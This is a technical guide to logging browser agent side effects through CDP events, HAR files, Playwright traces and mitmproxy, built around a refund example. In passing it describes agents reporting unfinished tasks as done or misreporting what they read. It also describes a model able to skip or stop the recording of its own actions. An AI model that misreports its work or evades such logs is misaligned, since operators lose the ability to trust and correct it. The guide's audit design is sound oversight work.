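# Recording the side effects of browser agent actions that do not appear on screen

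## What a click can change without the screen showing it

A browser agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would, with a large language model choosing each step. People use them to book travel, fill in forms, send messages and manage accounts. Each click, keystroke or similar input the agent makes in a web page is a graphical user interface (GUI) action. Many GUI actions only rearrange what is on the screen, but others cause a change outside the page, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to a customer. Such a change is a side effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

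Side effects are hard to document because an agent's log consists largely of screenshots, while the changes happen on other computers. For example, an agent working in a company's billing portal might open a customer's request for a $240 refund and click "Approve". If the page looks the same afterward, the screenshots don't show whether the company paid out the $240 or the click did nothing.

### How the agent works and what its log holds

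A browser agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, which Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call the harness in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Only the harness interacts with the website directly. It captures the current state of the page and sends it to the model, which replies with an action, such as a click at given coordinates. The harness performs that action in the browser and captures the page again, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no more actions. OpenAI's *Computer use*, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and a guide from Google describe the same basic loop for each company's own models.

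*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) lists the views of a page that a model may be given: screenshots, the DOM (Document Object Model, the tree of elements that the browser builds from a page's code), the accessibility tree (a simpler version of that tree, made for screen readers), and mixtures of these. Screenshots leave out whatever the page hides, such as the items in a closed dropdown menu. The DOM is fuller but can exceed a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and its user pays for. None of these views includes the traffic between the browser and the website's servers, where a side effect begins.

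An ordinary log of a run holds the task, the actions that the model requested, and some screenshots, often fewer than a reader would expect. In Anthropic's toolset, only two actions, taking a screenshot and zooming in, must return an image. After a click, the harness may return a short text such as "OK", which confirms only that it delivered the click. The model can also request several actions in one turn, so a click, a typed line and a key press may share a single screenshot. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write scripts to operate the interface, and one script can contain loops and conditions. The log may then hold code and its output instead of a list of clicks. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitoring program and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

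### From the click to the database

When the agent clicks "Approve", the browser passes the click to the page, and a script that the portal's developers attached to the button runs. The script composes a message to the portal's server in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use. In simplified form it might look like this:

```
POST /refunds/approve HTTP/1.1
Host: billing.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
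Cookie: session=(secret value)

{"customer": "Example Ltd", "amount": 240, "currency": "USD"}
```

The first word is the method, the kind of operation the browser wants. The path comes next and, together with the host name on the next line, makes up the URL, the address of the thing to operate on. The lines that follow are headers, labelled pieces of information about the request. One of them carries a cookie, a value the server gave the browser earlier, usually at login, which the browser sends back with each request. The body, below the blank line, is the data for the server to work on.

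HTTP is stateless, meaning that a server can interpret each request without reference to earlier ones, so the server relies on the cookie to tie this request to a logged-in account. The cookie does not show whether a person or an agent clicked, and nothing else in the request records a click. The current HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor in June 2022, uses "user agent" for any program that initiates requests and warns that the term does not imply a human is operating the program.

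On the server, the portal's code checks that the account is allowed to approve refunds and writes the new status to a database. It may also queue further jobs, such as instructing a payment company or emailing the customer. Then it sends a response with a three-digit status code. Codes from 200 to 299 mean that the server received, understood and accepted the request. Codes in the 300s require a further step, such as visiting another address. Codes in the 400s indicate a fault in the request, and codes in the 500s indicate a server failure. The script in the page reads the response and may or may not change the screen.

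A recorder in the browser can capture the request and the response, but not the database write or the queued jobs. The HTTP standard states that the way a server stores things is hidden from clients, and that the exact effect of a request is known only at the server.

### Safe and idempotent methods

An HTTP request's method indicates what the client wants, so it is the obvious place to look for requests that change something. The HTTP standard defines a method as safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", that is, if the client does not request or expect any change on the server. A method is idempotent if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect on the server as one.

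| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | The current content at this address | Yes | Yes |
| HEAD | The same, without the content itself | Yes | Yes |
| QUERY | The result of the query in the body | Yes | Yes |
| POST | Processing of the body by the address's own rules | No | No |
| PUT | Replacement of what is at this address with the body | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Removal of what is at this address | No | Yes |

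*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) introduced QUERY for requests that resemble a POST but only read data. Before that, sites usually used POST for searches that were too long or too private for a URL. Many still do, so a POST in a log doesn't prove that anything changed.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A request counts as safe because of what the client asks for, but the server may do more. In the RFC Editor's example, a user clicks an advertisement, the browser sends a safe request, and the advertiser's account is charged. Under the standard, the client did not request this extra behaviour and "cannot be held accountable" for it, but a record of side effects still has to include the charge. Some sites also put actions into plain links, such as "page?do=delete". The standard requires the site's owner to disable such an action for safe methods, because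 programs that follow every link on a page would otherwise trigger it, but nothing enforces this rule. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, points out that only the application's own code, not the web server software beneath it, can keep a GET harmless.

Idempotence matters when a response goes missing. If the connection drops after the browser sends a request but before a response arrives, the browser can't tell whether the server acted. It can simply resend a PUT. Under the standard, clients should not automatically retry a POST unless they can determine that a repeat is harmless or that the server never applied the original, but according to the standard, some clients take the risk anyway. One click on "Approve" can therefore produce two requests and, if the portal has no guard against duplicates, two refunds of $240.

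### How the screen and the server come apart

The unchanged page in the refund case is ordinary behaviour. A server can return HTTP status code 204 to signal that it has carried out the request and has no content to send back, so the browser can stay on the current page. Document editors commonly use this code for "save". The standard assumes that the user's software will give some sign of success, but if the page's developers didn't write that part, the person or agent sees no sign that the request succeeded.

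A page can also show a success before the server confirms it. To make a site feel fast, developers often have the script display "Approved" at the moment of the click, send the request in the background, and remove the word if the server refuses. A screenshot taken in that interval shows an approval that the server may still refuse. If the agent closes the tab before the page is corrected, no screenshot will show the refusal.

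Other effects happen after the agent has moved on. A server returns status code 202 when it has accepted a request but not finished processing it, and it may later decline to do so. The HTTP standard calls this response "intentionally noncommittal" and gives the example of a batch process that runs once a day. HTTP has no way to send a second status code when the work is done, so the server has to report the outcome another way. *202 Accepted*, a developer's article on the code, mentions an email to the user or a separate address where the client can check the job's status. A browser recording that stops when the agent's session ends will include the 202 but not any later outcome.

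Often the effect is in a different system. When an agent issues a refund in a billing portal, a payment company moves the money and a mail service sends the email, and the agent's browser has no connection to either. Even within one site, a request can change more than its target. A PUT request that replaces the current version of an article may also create an entry in the version history and new links between pages.

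Finally, a page can display success when the server has stored nothing, and an agent that relies on the page will then report an unfinished task as done. Researchers have counted such failures in tests of agents. In a practice exercise in OpenAI's guide, a model fills in a form for a visitor badge and clicks "Create badge", and the page displays "Badge ready: Mira". The exercise blocks every network request, so the message comes from a script in the page and no server receives the data. This is harmless in an exercise, but a live site can look the same after a failed request if its script shows the success message without checking the response. A server can also store a change that another user overwrites a moment later, which is why, under the standard, a successful PUT does not guarantee that the change will be observable afterwards.

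The opposite error can do more harm. If the response to the refund request is lost, the page may display an error even though the server has approved the refund. Anthropic notes that its model, Claude, sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after each step, evaluate the result and try again if the step failed. This works well when a menu doesn't open, but if the page doesn't change after the agent clicks "Approve", the agent could approve the refund twice. OpenAI's advice to "check the saved result before reporting success" is better suited to payments, provided that the agent checks the server's copy and not the text already on the page.

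### Four claims about one click

"The refund went through" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others. For the $240 refund there are four claims to establish:

1. The browser sent the request. A message asking the portal to approve the refund left the agent's browser.
2. The service accepted it. The portal's server replied that it had taken the request on.
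3. The service stored the change. The portal's database lists the refund as approved.
4. The consequence reached a third party. The customer's bank received $240, or the customer received the email.

Evidence of one of these stages does not establish the next. A 202 response shows that the server accepted the request, but not that it stored the change. An approval can sit in the database while the payment job that depends on it fails every night. Missing evidence of an early stage also does not rule out the later ones. If a response is lost, the refund may be stored and paid even though the browser's records contain no sign that the server accepted the request.

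The agent's screenshots are not evidence for or against any of the four claims. The picture from before the click shows a $240 refund and an "Approve" button, the log shows a click at the button's coordinates, and the picture from after the click is identical. A working request with a 204 response would produce these records, but so would a click that landed while the button was inactive or a script that crashed before it sent anything. If the page had changed to "Approved", that would be weak evidence that the server had accepted the request, because a script can easily write the word by itself. The pictures do establish what the agent had in front of it and what it tried to do.

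### Who needs the record

A user who contests a payment that an agent made has to show what they asked the agent to do and what reached the other party. Screenshots and the task text help show the instructions. To show the payment, the user needs records from the service or the bank, along with evidence linking those records to a particular click, since the user may have made a similar payment by hand that day.

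An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, has less time. Shah and Kathrotia describe the operator's task after an incident as finding out why the agent acted, which input caused the action, and whether the recovery restored a safe state. They note that on live websites nobody can roll back a submitted form or a sent message. The operator of the billing agent must therefore learn quickly whether the portal stored the approval, to choose between trying again, cancelling a payment still in the queue, and asking the customer for the money back. Shah and Kathrotia also tested a log of the agent's tool calls on 120 runs into which they had introduced faults. The log led to the faulty step 16.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% for their own fuller record. They chose faults that their record was built to catch, mostly in the agent's memory and permissions, so the gap probably overstates the record's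 advantage. The test also doesn't measure how many web side effects a log would miss.

An auditor reviews many runs together and checks whether the list is complete. This means finding the refunds that match a recorded click and any refunds in the portal's books that don't. The auditor also has to trust the log, and an agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for that trust. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the records to a store the agent cannot modify, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

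## Recording requests and actions inside the browser

A recording from inside the browser can establish the first of the four claims about the refund, that the browser sent the request. It often also supplies evidence for the second, that the service accepted the request. The browser holds each request before encrypting it and each response after decrypting it, and it tracks which page and script started the request.

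These recordings come in two main forms. An HTTP Archive (HAR) file lists a session's requests and responses in JSON. An automation trace puts the agent's actions, page snapshots and network traffic on one timeline. In Chrome, both are built from the same stream of browser events.

### The events of one request

Outside software observes and controls a Chromium browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP). Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge. The protocol is divided into domains, one for each part of the browser, and the Network domain covers requests. A recorder must send the command `Network.enable` before the agent opens its first page, because the browser reports network events only after it receives that command.

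Chrome DevTools' *Network Domain*, the protocol's reference page, describes the events that follow when a page makes a request:

| Event | When the browser emits it | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| `requestWillBeSent` | The page is about to send a request | Address, method, body, initiator, time |
| `requestWillBeSentExtraInfo` | The network code has more detail on the request | Headers exactly as sent; cookies sent and withheld |
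| `responseReceived` | A response is available | Status code, headers, server address, use of the cache |
| `responseReceivedExtraInfo` | The network code has more detail on the response | Headers exactly as received; the true status code |
| `loadingFinished` | The whole response has arrived | Time and total size |
| `loadingFailed` | The request has failed | Error text, and whether something cancelled or blocked the request |

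The two "ExtraInfo" events don't accompany every request, and either can arrive before or after the event it supplements. A recorder therefore has to match events by identifier rather than by order.

The first event for a request shows only that the page was about to send it. A response from the server proves that the request left the browser, but a failure may not show whether it did. If the browser could not find the server's address, it sent nothing. If the connection broke before a reply arrived, or the page cancelled the request halfway, the server may still have acted on it.

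A recorder can also log a failure when the action succeeded on the server. Browsers restrict what a page may read from a different site under rules called cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). When a response breaks these rules, the browser withholds it from the page and emits no `responseReceived` event, although `responseReceivedExtraInfo` can still include the server's status code. Suppose the "Approve" button sends its request to a separate payment host, which approves the refund but leaves out a required CORS header. The page then reports an error, and a simple recorder logs a failure even though the refund went through.

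A status of 200 can also be misleading, because the browser sometimes answers a request from its own cache without contacting the server. The `requestServedFromCache` event marks these cases.

### Identifiers and redirects

Each event in the table has a `requestId`, which is shared by all events of the same request. `requestWillBeSent` can also include a `frameId` and a `loaderId`. The `frameId` identifies a frame, which is either the page itself or a page embedded in it, such as a payment company's card form. The `loaderId` identifies one loading of a document, so it changes when the frame moves to a new page. The `loaderId` is empty if the request came from a worker, a script that runs apart from any page. These two identifiers help an investigator separate the approval page's requests from those of an embedded form or the page the agent opened next.

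The `requestId` is less precise than its name suggests. Chromium's definition of the protocol cautions that it does not identify the individual HTTP requests within one network request. Redirects are the usual case. Many web applications answer a successful POST with a redirect, so that the browser loads an ordinary page next. If the billing portal did this, the recorder would receive something like the following:

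```
requestWillBeSent   id 88.14   POST /refunds/approve
requestWillBeSent   id 88.14   GET  /refunds     redirectResponse: 303
responseReceived    id 88.14   status 200
loadingFinished     id 88.14
```

The POST is the commit request, meaning the request the browser sends to make the lasting change. It gets no `responseReceived` event of its own. Its response, with status 303, appears in the `redirectResponse` field of the second `requestWillBeSent` event. A recorder that keeps one row per `requestId` and overwrites it with each new event will end up with only a harmless GET with status 200 and no trace of the approval. The recorder should number the steps of a redirect and keep a row for each.

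### Two clocks

`requestWillBeSent` includes two times. `wallTime` is UTC time in seconds since the start of 1970. `timestamp` counts seconds from an arbitrary point in the past and never decreases. Of the later events in the table, those that include a time have only `timestamp`.

The recorder needs both UTC time and a steadily increasing count of elapsed time. Only UTC time can be compared with a bank statement or a server's log. However, the computer may correct its UTC clock during a session, which could make a response appear to precede its request. The count avoids this problem, so it is the better basis for order and duration within a session.

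The difference between `wallTime` and `timestamp` in the first event can be used to convert the other timestamps to clock time. For example, if the refund request has a `timestamp` of 86214.530 and a `wallTime` equal to 14:03:07.412 UTC on 5 October 2026, a response with a `timestamp` of 86214.715 came 0.185 seconds later, at 14:03:07.597.

### The initiator

The initiator records what started a request. Its type is `parser` if the page's markup triggered the request, as with an image, and `script` if JavaScript did. The remaining types cover preloading, signed exchanges (a way of packaging web pages), the preliminary requests that CORS requires, and everything else, which is labeled `other`.

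When a script starts a request, the initiator can include a stack trace, the chain of functions running at the time. A function called `approveRefund` in that chain would connect the request to the button far better than the time alone. According to Chromium, the stack requires a second domain, Debugger, so a recorder that enables only Network may record that a script was responsible but not which one. When the markup starts a request, the initiator gives a file address and a position in the file.

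The same event has a `hasUserGesture` flag, which marks requests that a user gesture initiated. The flag defaults to false, so a false value is only weak evidence that no click was involved. The later section on linking requests to clicks discusses how far the initiator can support a claim about cause.

### Fetching the bodies

The request body holds the amount and the customer, and the response body may hold a refund number, so a record without them is much less useful. The browser's events do not reliably include either body.

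A short request body arrives in `requestWillBeSent`. If the body is too long, the browser leaves it out and sets the flag `hasPostData`. The recorder can raise the limit when it enables the domain, or fetch the body with the command `getRequestPostData`. That command omits files from multipart requests, the format that web forms use for uploads. If the agent attached a contract to a form, the recorder would have to get a copy of the file from somewhere else.

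The recorder always has to request response bodies separately. It waits for `loadingFinished` and then sends `getResponseBody` with the request's identifier. It should do this immediately because the browser keeps bodies in a buffer of limited size, by default in the process that displays the page. When the tab moves to a different site, that process may end, and the bodies are lost with it. For example, if a click approves a refund and then sends the tab to a payment company's site, the recorder could lose the confirmation. An experimental option, `enableDurableMessages`, stores response bodies outside that process. It is off by default and requires the recorder to set a total buffer size.

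Another experimental command, `replayXHR`, sends an earlier request again, with the same method, address and body. An investigator who runs it on the refund request to see what happened could approve the refund a second time.

Some pages open a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages in both directions, and a click then sends a message over it instead of a separate HTTP request. CDP reports each message with its content and monotonic time, but it reports the initiator only when the connection is created. The record may therefore identify the script that opened the WebSocket when the page loaded but not the script that later sent the message.

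### The refund request in a HAR file

A program can store CDP events as they arrive, but few other tools would read the result. HAR is the common format for exchanging such records. *HAR 1.2 released* (Odvarko, 2010) announced the version that Chrome's exporter still writes. A HAR file consists of one `log` object containing the format version, the name of the program that made the file, a list of pages, and a list of entries, one per request.

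Shortened, Chrome's entry for the refund request might look like this:

```json
{
  "startedDateTime": "2026-10-05T14:03:07.412Z",
  "time": 186,
  "pageref": "page_3",
  "serverIPAddress": "203.0.113.20",
  "connection": "443",
  "request": {
    "method": "POST",
    "url": "https://billing.example.com/refunds/approve",
    "postData": {
      "mimeType": "application/json",
      "text": "{\"customer\": \"Example Ltd\", \"amount\": 240, \"currency\": \"USD\"}"
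    }
  },
  "response": {
    "status": 204,
    "headers": [
      {"name": "Date", "value": "Mon, 05 Oct 2026 14:03:07 GMT"}
    ],
    "content": {"size": 0},
    "redirectURL": "",
    "_error": null
  },
  "timings": {"blocked": 2, "send": 1, "wait": 182, "receive": 1},
  "_initiator": {
    "type": "script",
    "stack": {"callFrames": [{
      "functionName": "approveRefund",
      "url": "https://billing.example.com/app.js",
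      "lineNumber": 811
    }]}
  },
  "_resourceType": "fetch",
  "_connectionId": "512"
}
```

`startedDateTime` is the moment the browser issued the request, and `time` is the total duration in milliseconds. The `timings` object divides that duration into phases. Here the browser held the request for 2 milliseconds, took 1 to send it, waited 182 for the server and took 1 to receive the response. `pageref` refers to the item in the list of pages for the page that was loaded at the time.

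The `postData` field under `request` contains the body the browser sent, including the amount. The 204 status under `response` explains why the page did not change. The `Date` header comes from the server's clock, so a large gap between it and `startedDateTime` would show that either the server's clock or the browser's is wrong. If the server had redirected the browser, `redirectURL` would contain the next address.

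In Chromium's source code, the exporter fills the `connection` field with the server's port number. This is 443 for nearly every secure website, so the field rarely distinguishes one connection from another. The connection's identifier is in `_connectionId`.

### What HAR leaves out

The underscore at the start of `_connectionId` marks a field that a browser maker or tool has added to the standard. Much of what CDP knows about the origin of a request survives only in such fields:

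| Information in CDP | Standard HAR 1.2 | Chrome's HAR export |
|---|---|---|
| What started the request | No | `_initiator`, without the column number |
| Type of resource, such as document or script | No | `_resourceType` |
| Text of a network error | No | `_error` |
| WebSocket messages | No | `_webSocketMessages` |
| The request's own identifier | No | No |
| Frame and loader identifiers | No | No |
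| Whether a user gesture started the request | No | No |

When one request triggers another, Chrome's `_initiator` field may give the `requestId` of the first. But the entries in the file do not include their own `requestId`, so a reader cannot use it to find the first request.

In *Suggestions for HAR 1.3*, an old discussion on the format's mailing list, one contributor asked that each request record whether the user, the page or a script had caused it. The standard still has no such field, so a HAR file from another browser or tool may lack the initiator. A test export will show whether it is included.

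*The Sad State of HAR* (ericlaw, 2015) noted that the HAR format did not specify how to encode WebSocket messages or binary request bodies. Chrome has since added its own field for WebSocket messages. Mozilla has an open bug about their absence from Firefox's exports, and a contributor has worked on a patch with a field called `_messages`. According to comments in Chrome's exporter, the browser decodes binary request bodies as UTF-8 text whatever their real encoding, so the exported body may not match the bytes sent.

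ericlaw also found that the command "Save as HAR with content" in Chrome 47 did not save the content. That version is more than ten years old, but the check it calls for takes seconds: open the file and look for the body of a known response.

By default, Chrome also leaves the `Cookie`, `Set-Cookie` and `Authorization` headers out of the HAR file it exports, which Chromium calls a sanitized HAR. Users must change a setting to export the full version. The sanitized file is safer to share, but it can't show which login session approved the refund. Its request and response bodies may still contain secrets, which the later section on protecting the record covers.

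### What a Playwright trace stores

A HAR file contains no clicks. Playwright, an open-source library for controlling browsers from a program, can record them together with the traffic. According to Playwright's *Tracing*, the reference for its Python version, a script starts the recording before the agent acts and saves it to a file at the end. The following sketch does this for the refund and writes a HAR file as well:

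```python
context = browser.new_context(record_har_path="run.har")
context.tracing.start(screenshots=True, snapshots=True)
try:
    page = context.new_page()
    page.goto("https://billing.example.com/refunds")
    with page.expect_response("**/refunds/approve"):
        page.get_by_role("button", name="Approve").click()
finally:
    context.tracing.stop(path="run-trace.zip")
    context.close()
```

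A context is a separate browser profile with its own cookies. `expect_response` makes the script wait for the portal's response. Without it, the script could stop recording after the click but before the response arrived. The `finally` block saves the trace even if the wait times out and raises an error.

The action log in the resulting trace lists the calls that the script made through Playwright, such as opening a page or clicking a button, with their times. The network log holds requests and responses, and a folder of resources holds the material for showing the page again. The trace also includes console messages, which are notes and errors that a page's scripts write for developers. Playwright's Trace Viewer displays all of this on one timeline, with a snapshot of the page before and after each action.

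These snapshots are copies of the DOM, so they can show whether the "Approve" button had the `disabled` attribute when the agent clicked it, which the screenshots left unclear. If the attribute was absent and the network log has no POST after the click, a crashed script becomes a more likely explanation.

The `snapshots` option turns on both DOM snapshots and the recording of network activity, so an operator who switches it off to save disk space will also lose the record of requests.

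Playwright also lets the script name a group of calls. A harness could use the model's turn number as the name, which would link each click in the trace to the step in the agent's log where the model requested it. But the action log covers only what passes through Playwright. If a person takes over the browser window and clicks "Approve", the resulting request appears in the network log, but the click does not appear in the action log.

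### When the session ends abruptly

By default, Playwright collects the trace while the script runs and packs it into a zip file when the script calls `stop`. If the program crashes or the machine shuts down before then, the operator has no finished trace. This is a weakness because operators most need the record in cases such as a crash just after a payment.

Version 1.59 of Playwright added an option called `live`, which writes the trace to an unarchived file as the actions occur, so a crash should lose only the last moments of the trace. In older versions, the script can divide a session into chunks and save each one separately, for example after every refund, but a crash can still lose the chunk in progress.

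Playwright's HAR recording has a similar limit. In Debian's *test_har.py*, a copy of Playwright's own tests, each test closes the browser context before it reads the HAR file. A harness that kills the browser at the end of a task may therefore leave no HAR file. The tests also cover a setting that omits response content, which would remove any refund number from the file.

If the session ends before a response arrives, no browser setting can preserve that response. The record will show a request with no outcome, and the operator has to check the service to find out whether it stored the change.

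### HAR alone, trace alone, or both

A HAR file is enough on its own when you only need to know what the browser sent. It can show a POST for $240 at 14:03:07 and the server's response, and many tools can read the format. If it includes Chrome's `_initiator` field, it may also identify the function responsible for the request. It can't show whether the agent triggered the request by clicking "Approve" or the page sent it on a timer.

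If an operator can keep only one, a trace is the better choice because it contains the click, the state of the button and the request. Its main drawback is that it depends on Playwright's own viewer and file format, which may be inconvenient for an auditor or a bank. The documentation also doesn't list the initiator among the trace's contents, so a script that needs the initiator should collect it through CDP.

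Keeping both files makes sense for agents that can move money, delete records or send messages. The files duplicate much of the traffic and so take more storage, but an investigator can check one against the other. The refund POST, for example, should appear in both with the same address, body and starting time. A request that appears in only one file is a sign that a recorder started late, stopped early or failed. Agreement is weaker evidence that the record is complete, because both recorders take their data from the same browser and can miss the same activity, as the next section describes.

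### Recording with one's own code or through Playwright's MCP server

An operator who writes the automation code has the widest choice. Besides the trace and the HAR file, the code can open a direct CDP session for each tab and save the raw events. A workable order is:

1. Start the trace and the HAR recording when creating the browser context.
2. Open a CDP session for each new tab and enable the Network and Debugger domains before the tab loads a page.
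3. Write every event to disk as it arrives, with a separate row for each step of a redirect.
4. Fetch each response body as soon as `loadingFinished` arrives.
5. After the agent's last action, wait for outstanding responses, then stop the trace and close the context.

The raw events fill the gaps in the other two files, since they include the identifiers, both clocks and the initiator. They also survive a recorder crash because the code writes them to disk immediately. An operator with little time could record only POST, PUT and DELETE requests this way, but would miss actions that some sites trigger with GET requests.

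Many agents reach Playwright through a ready-made server instead. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to offer tools to a language model, and Playwright's MCP server offers tools for opening pages, clicking and filling in forms. Playwright's *Tracing* page for this server describes two more, `browser_start_tracing` and `browser_stop_tracing`, which are available only if the operator starts the server with the `devtools` capability. The server writes the action log, the network log and the resources to a folder as the agent works, so the files can be used before the agent finishes.

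Playwright's example for the server is a failed checkout. The page displays only "Payment processing failed", but the console messages show that the POST request returned status 422 because a card number was required. The trace records these messages next to the click, which explains why the payment did not go through.

This arrangement is weak because the model may have access to the tools that start and stop the recording. It could fail to start a trace, or stop one before the last click. The harness should therefore start the recording before the model's first turn and withhold both tools from the model. The server's `--save-session` flag also saves a session log automatically. If the agent can edit files on the machine that stores the records, the harness should copy the records elsewhere as they grow, for the same reason Shah and Kathrotia gave for keeping logs out of the agent's reach.

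There is also a command-line version for agents that work by typing commands. According to Playwright's *Tracing* page for this version, `tracing-start` and `tracing-stop` control recording, and the tool saves a zip file when recording stops. The page describes the `--save-session` flag as saving traces for every session, while the MCP page describes it as saving a session log. A short test run will show which files a given installation writes.

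### Recording in a hosted browser

Some operators rent browsers that run on another company's servers. Cloudflare's *Session recording* describes the recorder for one such service, Browser Run. The recorder is still in beta and is off by default. The operator has to request recording when the session starts, by passing `recording: true` or adding a parameter to the CDP address, and cannot add it when reconnecting to an existing session.

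The recorder stores changes to the DOM, mouse and keyboard events, and page navigation with the open-source library rrweb. A viewer can replay these as a reconstruction of the session. The network activity is available separately, as plain JSON or a HAR 1.2 file. Cloudflare keeps a separate record for each tab, and a program must request each tab's network activity by the tab's identifier. If the portal opened the refund in a second tab, the first tab's HAR file would not include the approval.

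The replay masks the contents of all input fields, so a viewer can't see what payment amount the agent typed. It also leaves out embedded frames from other sites, and card forms are often embedded this way. The network record may show the amount, since it includes request payloads when they are available.

A Cloudflare recording can last at most two hours, so a longer task needs more than one session. Cloudflare deletes recordings 30 days after the session ends. A customer may dispute a payment after that, so an operator who wants to be able to respond to the dispute should download the events and the HAR files soon after each run. The download address may return status 404 for a short while after the session closes because the recording isn't ready, so the program should try again before reporting that no recording exists.

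### Recording in a user's own browser

When an agent works in a person's ordinary Chrome window, that person can record the network traffic without writing code. They open the Network panel in Developer Tools before the task begins, because requests made earlier may not appear there, and turn on "Preserve log" to keep the list when the page changes. When the task ends, they export the list as a HAR file.

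A browser extension can automate part of this using a Chrome interface that returns the contents of the Network panel as HAR, either all at once or one entry at a time as each request finishes. For efficiency, the interface leaves out the content of responses, so the extension has to call `getContent()` for each one it wants. The interface is part of the Developer Tools, so requests made before the user opened the tools may be missing. An extension can also get CDP events through a separate interface, `chrome.debugger`, if the user grants it that permission.

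Neither method records what the agent decided to do. An extension that monitors network requests can store the refund POST, but the click and the model's reason for it are in the agent's log.

### Consumer browser agents

Companies sell consumer browser agents as a single product that includes the model, the harness and sometimes the browser. The vendor therefore controls the log, so users can export only what the product allows. A conversation history or a set of screenshots would not show whether the browser sent a particular request.

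The most important fact to establish is where the browser runs. If the agent operates a browser on the user's own computer, the user may still be able to export a HAR file from the Developer Tools, regardless of what the vendor provides. If the browser runs on the vendor's servers, the requests never pass through the user's machine, so the user cannot record them there and has to rely on the vendor's log and the records of the services that received them.

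A company that buys such a product for its staff should settle the export terms before the agent handles payments. A useful export would list each GUI action with its time in UTC, and each request with its address, method and status code. The administrator should also find out how long the vendor keeps this data, whether deleting a conversation deletes it too, and whether an administrator can retrieve it without the employee's help. The administrator can't infer any of this from the term "audit log" in a product description, because such a log may record only that an employee signed in or started a task, and nothing about the $240.

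## Recording traffic at a proxy, and the requests each recorder misses

HAR files, traces and raw CDP events all come from inside the browser, so a request that the browser doesn't report will be missing from all three. An intercepting proxy is a separate program that decrypts, records and forwards traffic between the browser and the service. It gives the operator a second record of what left the browser and what came back. It can't show which click caused a request, so it works best alongside a browser recording.

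### How a proxy reads encrypted traffic

Almost all websites encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. Before a browser sends a request over TLS, it checks the site's certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The browser accepts the certificate only if a certificate authority (CA) it trusts has signed it. This check stops anyone between the browser and the site from posing as the site, so an ordinary proxy can pass the encrypted data along but can't read it.

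An intercepting proxy gets past the check by becoming a trusted CA. mitmproxy, an open-source proxy of this kind, includes its own CA, and the operator adds that CA's certificate to the ones the agent's browser trusts. If the browser then opens a new connection to send the refund request, the following happens:

1. The browser connects to the proxy and asks it for a connection to billing.example.com.
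2. The proxy replies that the connection is ready, although it has not yet contacted the portal.
3. The browser starts a TLS handshake, the exchange in which two computers agree on encryption keys, and gives the name of the site it wants.
4. The proxy pauses that handshake, opens its own TLS connection to the portal and receives the portal's real certificate.
5. The proxy copies the site names from the real certificate into a new one, signs it with its own CA and presents it to the browser.
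6. The browser accepts the new certificate and sends the refund request.
7. The proxy decrypts the request, logs it, encrypts it again and sends it to the portal.
8. The portal's response comes back the same way, and the proxy logs it too.

The log then holds each request's method, address, headers and body in readable form, including the session cookie. Anyone who obtained the CA's private key could pose as any website to that browser, so the operator should install the CA only where the agent works, not on an employee's everyday computer. Some operators instead set the browser to ignore certificate errors. That also works, but the browser would then accept impostor websites.

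Some business portals require a certificate from the browser in addition to a login. Because the proxy makes its own connection to the portal, it needs a copy of that certificate and its private key. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* gives the setting for supplying them.

### The proxy in WAREX

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, put a proxy of this kind between web agents and the websites of three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). To test how agents cope with failures, they used the proxy to delay pages, replace responses with server errors and insert pop-ups. The same design suits recording because it requires no change to the agent's code or the website's.

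They ran mitmproxy in a Linux sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent, and installed its CA there. A script attached to mitmproxy, known as an addon, decided what to do with each request. They describe three ways to send the agent's traffic through the proxy:

- For agents written in Python, they set the environment variables `http_proxy` and `https_proxy`, which Python's `requests` library obeys.
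- For agents that control a browser through Playwright, they gave Playwright the proxy's address.
- As a general solution, they wrote firewall rules that redirect all web traffic on the machine. These rules need administrator rights and affect every program, so they did not use them in their experiments.

The Playwright method is the simplest for a browser agent. The operator starts the proxy with one command:

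```
mitmdump -w refund-run.flows
```

`mitmdump` is the version of mitmproxy without a screen interface, and `-w` saves the traffic to a file. The harness then launches the browser with the proxy's address:

```python
browser = playwright.chromium.launch(
    proxy={"server": "http://127.0.0.1:8080"})
```

If the proxy requires a password, the operator should use Playwright 1.65 or later. According to Playwright's *Release notes*, that version stopped sending the proxy's credentials to websites.

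With the proxy running but no failures inserted, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it, and each task took roughly 10% longer. A recording proxy is therefore unlikely to disturb an agent much. But commercial sites that screen for bots may react differently, because the proxy connects to them instead of Chrome. Web Scraper's *HTTP3*, a post on a scraping company's blog, notes that bot detection now examines how a visitor connects as well as the visitor's address. Kara and colleagues also did not test whether the proxy captured every request.

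The experiment points to a risk in using a proxy log as evidence. The proxy could receive a normal page from the server and give the agent an error page instead. An operator who needs a reliable record should run the proxy without addons that alter traffic, or log each response both as the proxy received it and as the proxy sent it to the agent.

### What a proxy adds to a browser recording

A proxy log does not depend on the page or the automation tool. If the harness kills the browser and Playwright never writes its HAR file, the proxy keeps the exchanges it has already saved. The operator can run the proxy under a separate account or on a separate machine, where the agent can't stop it.

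The log is also better evidence than `requestWillBeSent` that a request left the browser, because the proxy logs only requests that reach it. If the browser answers a request from its own cache, the proxy has no entry.

The proxy also helps detect repeated requests. Kara and colleagues told agents to refresh the page after an error, which raised success rates in most of their tests. But on a live portal, refreshing a page that came from a submitted form can submit the form again. The proxy logs each copy of the request it receives, including any that the browser resends by itself, so an investigator can count how many times the browser sent the request to approve the $240.

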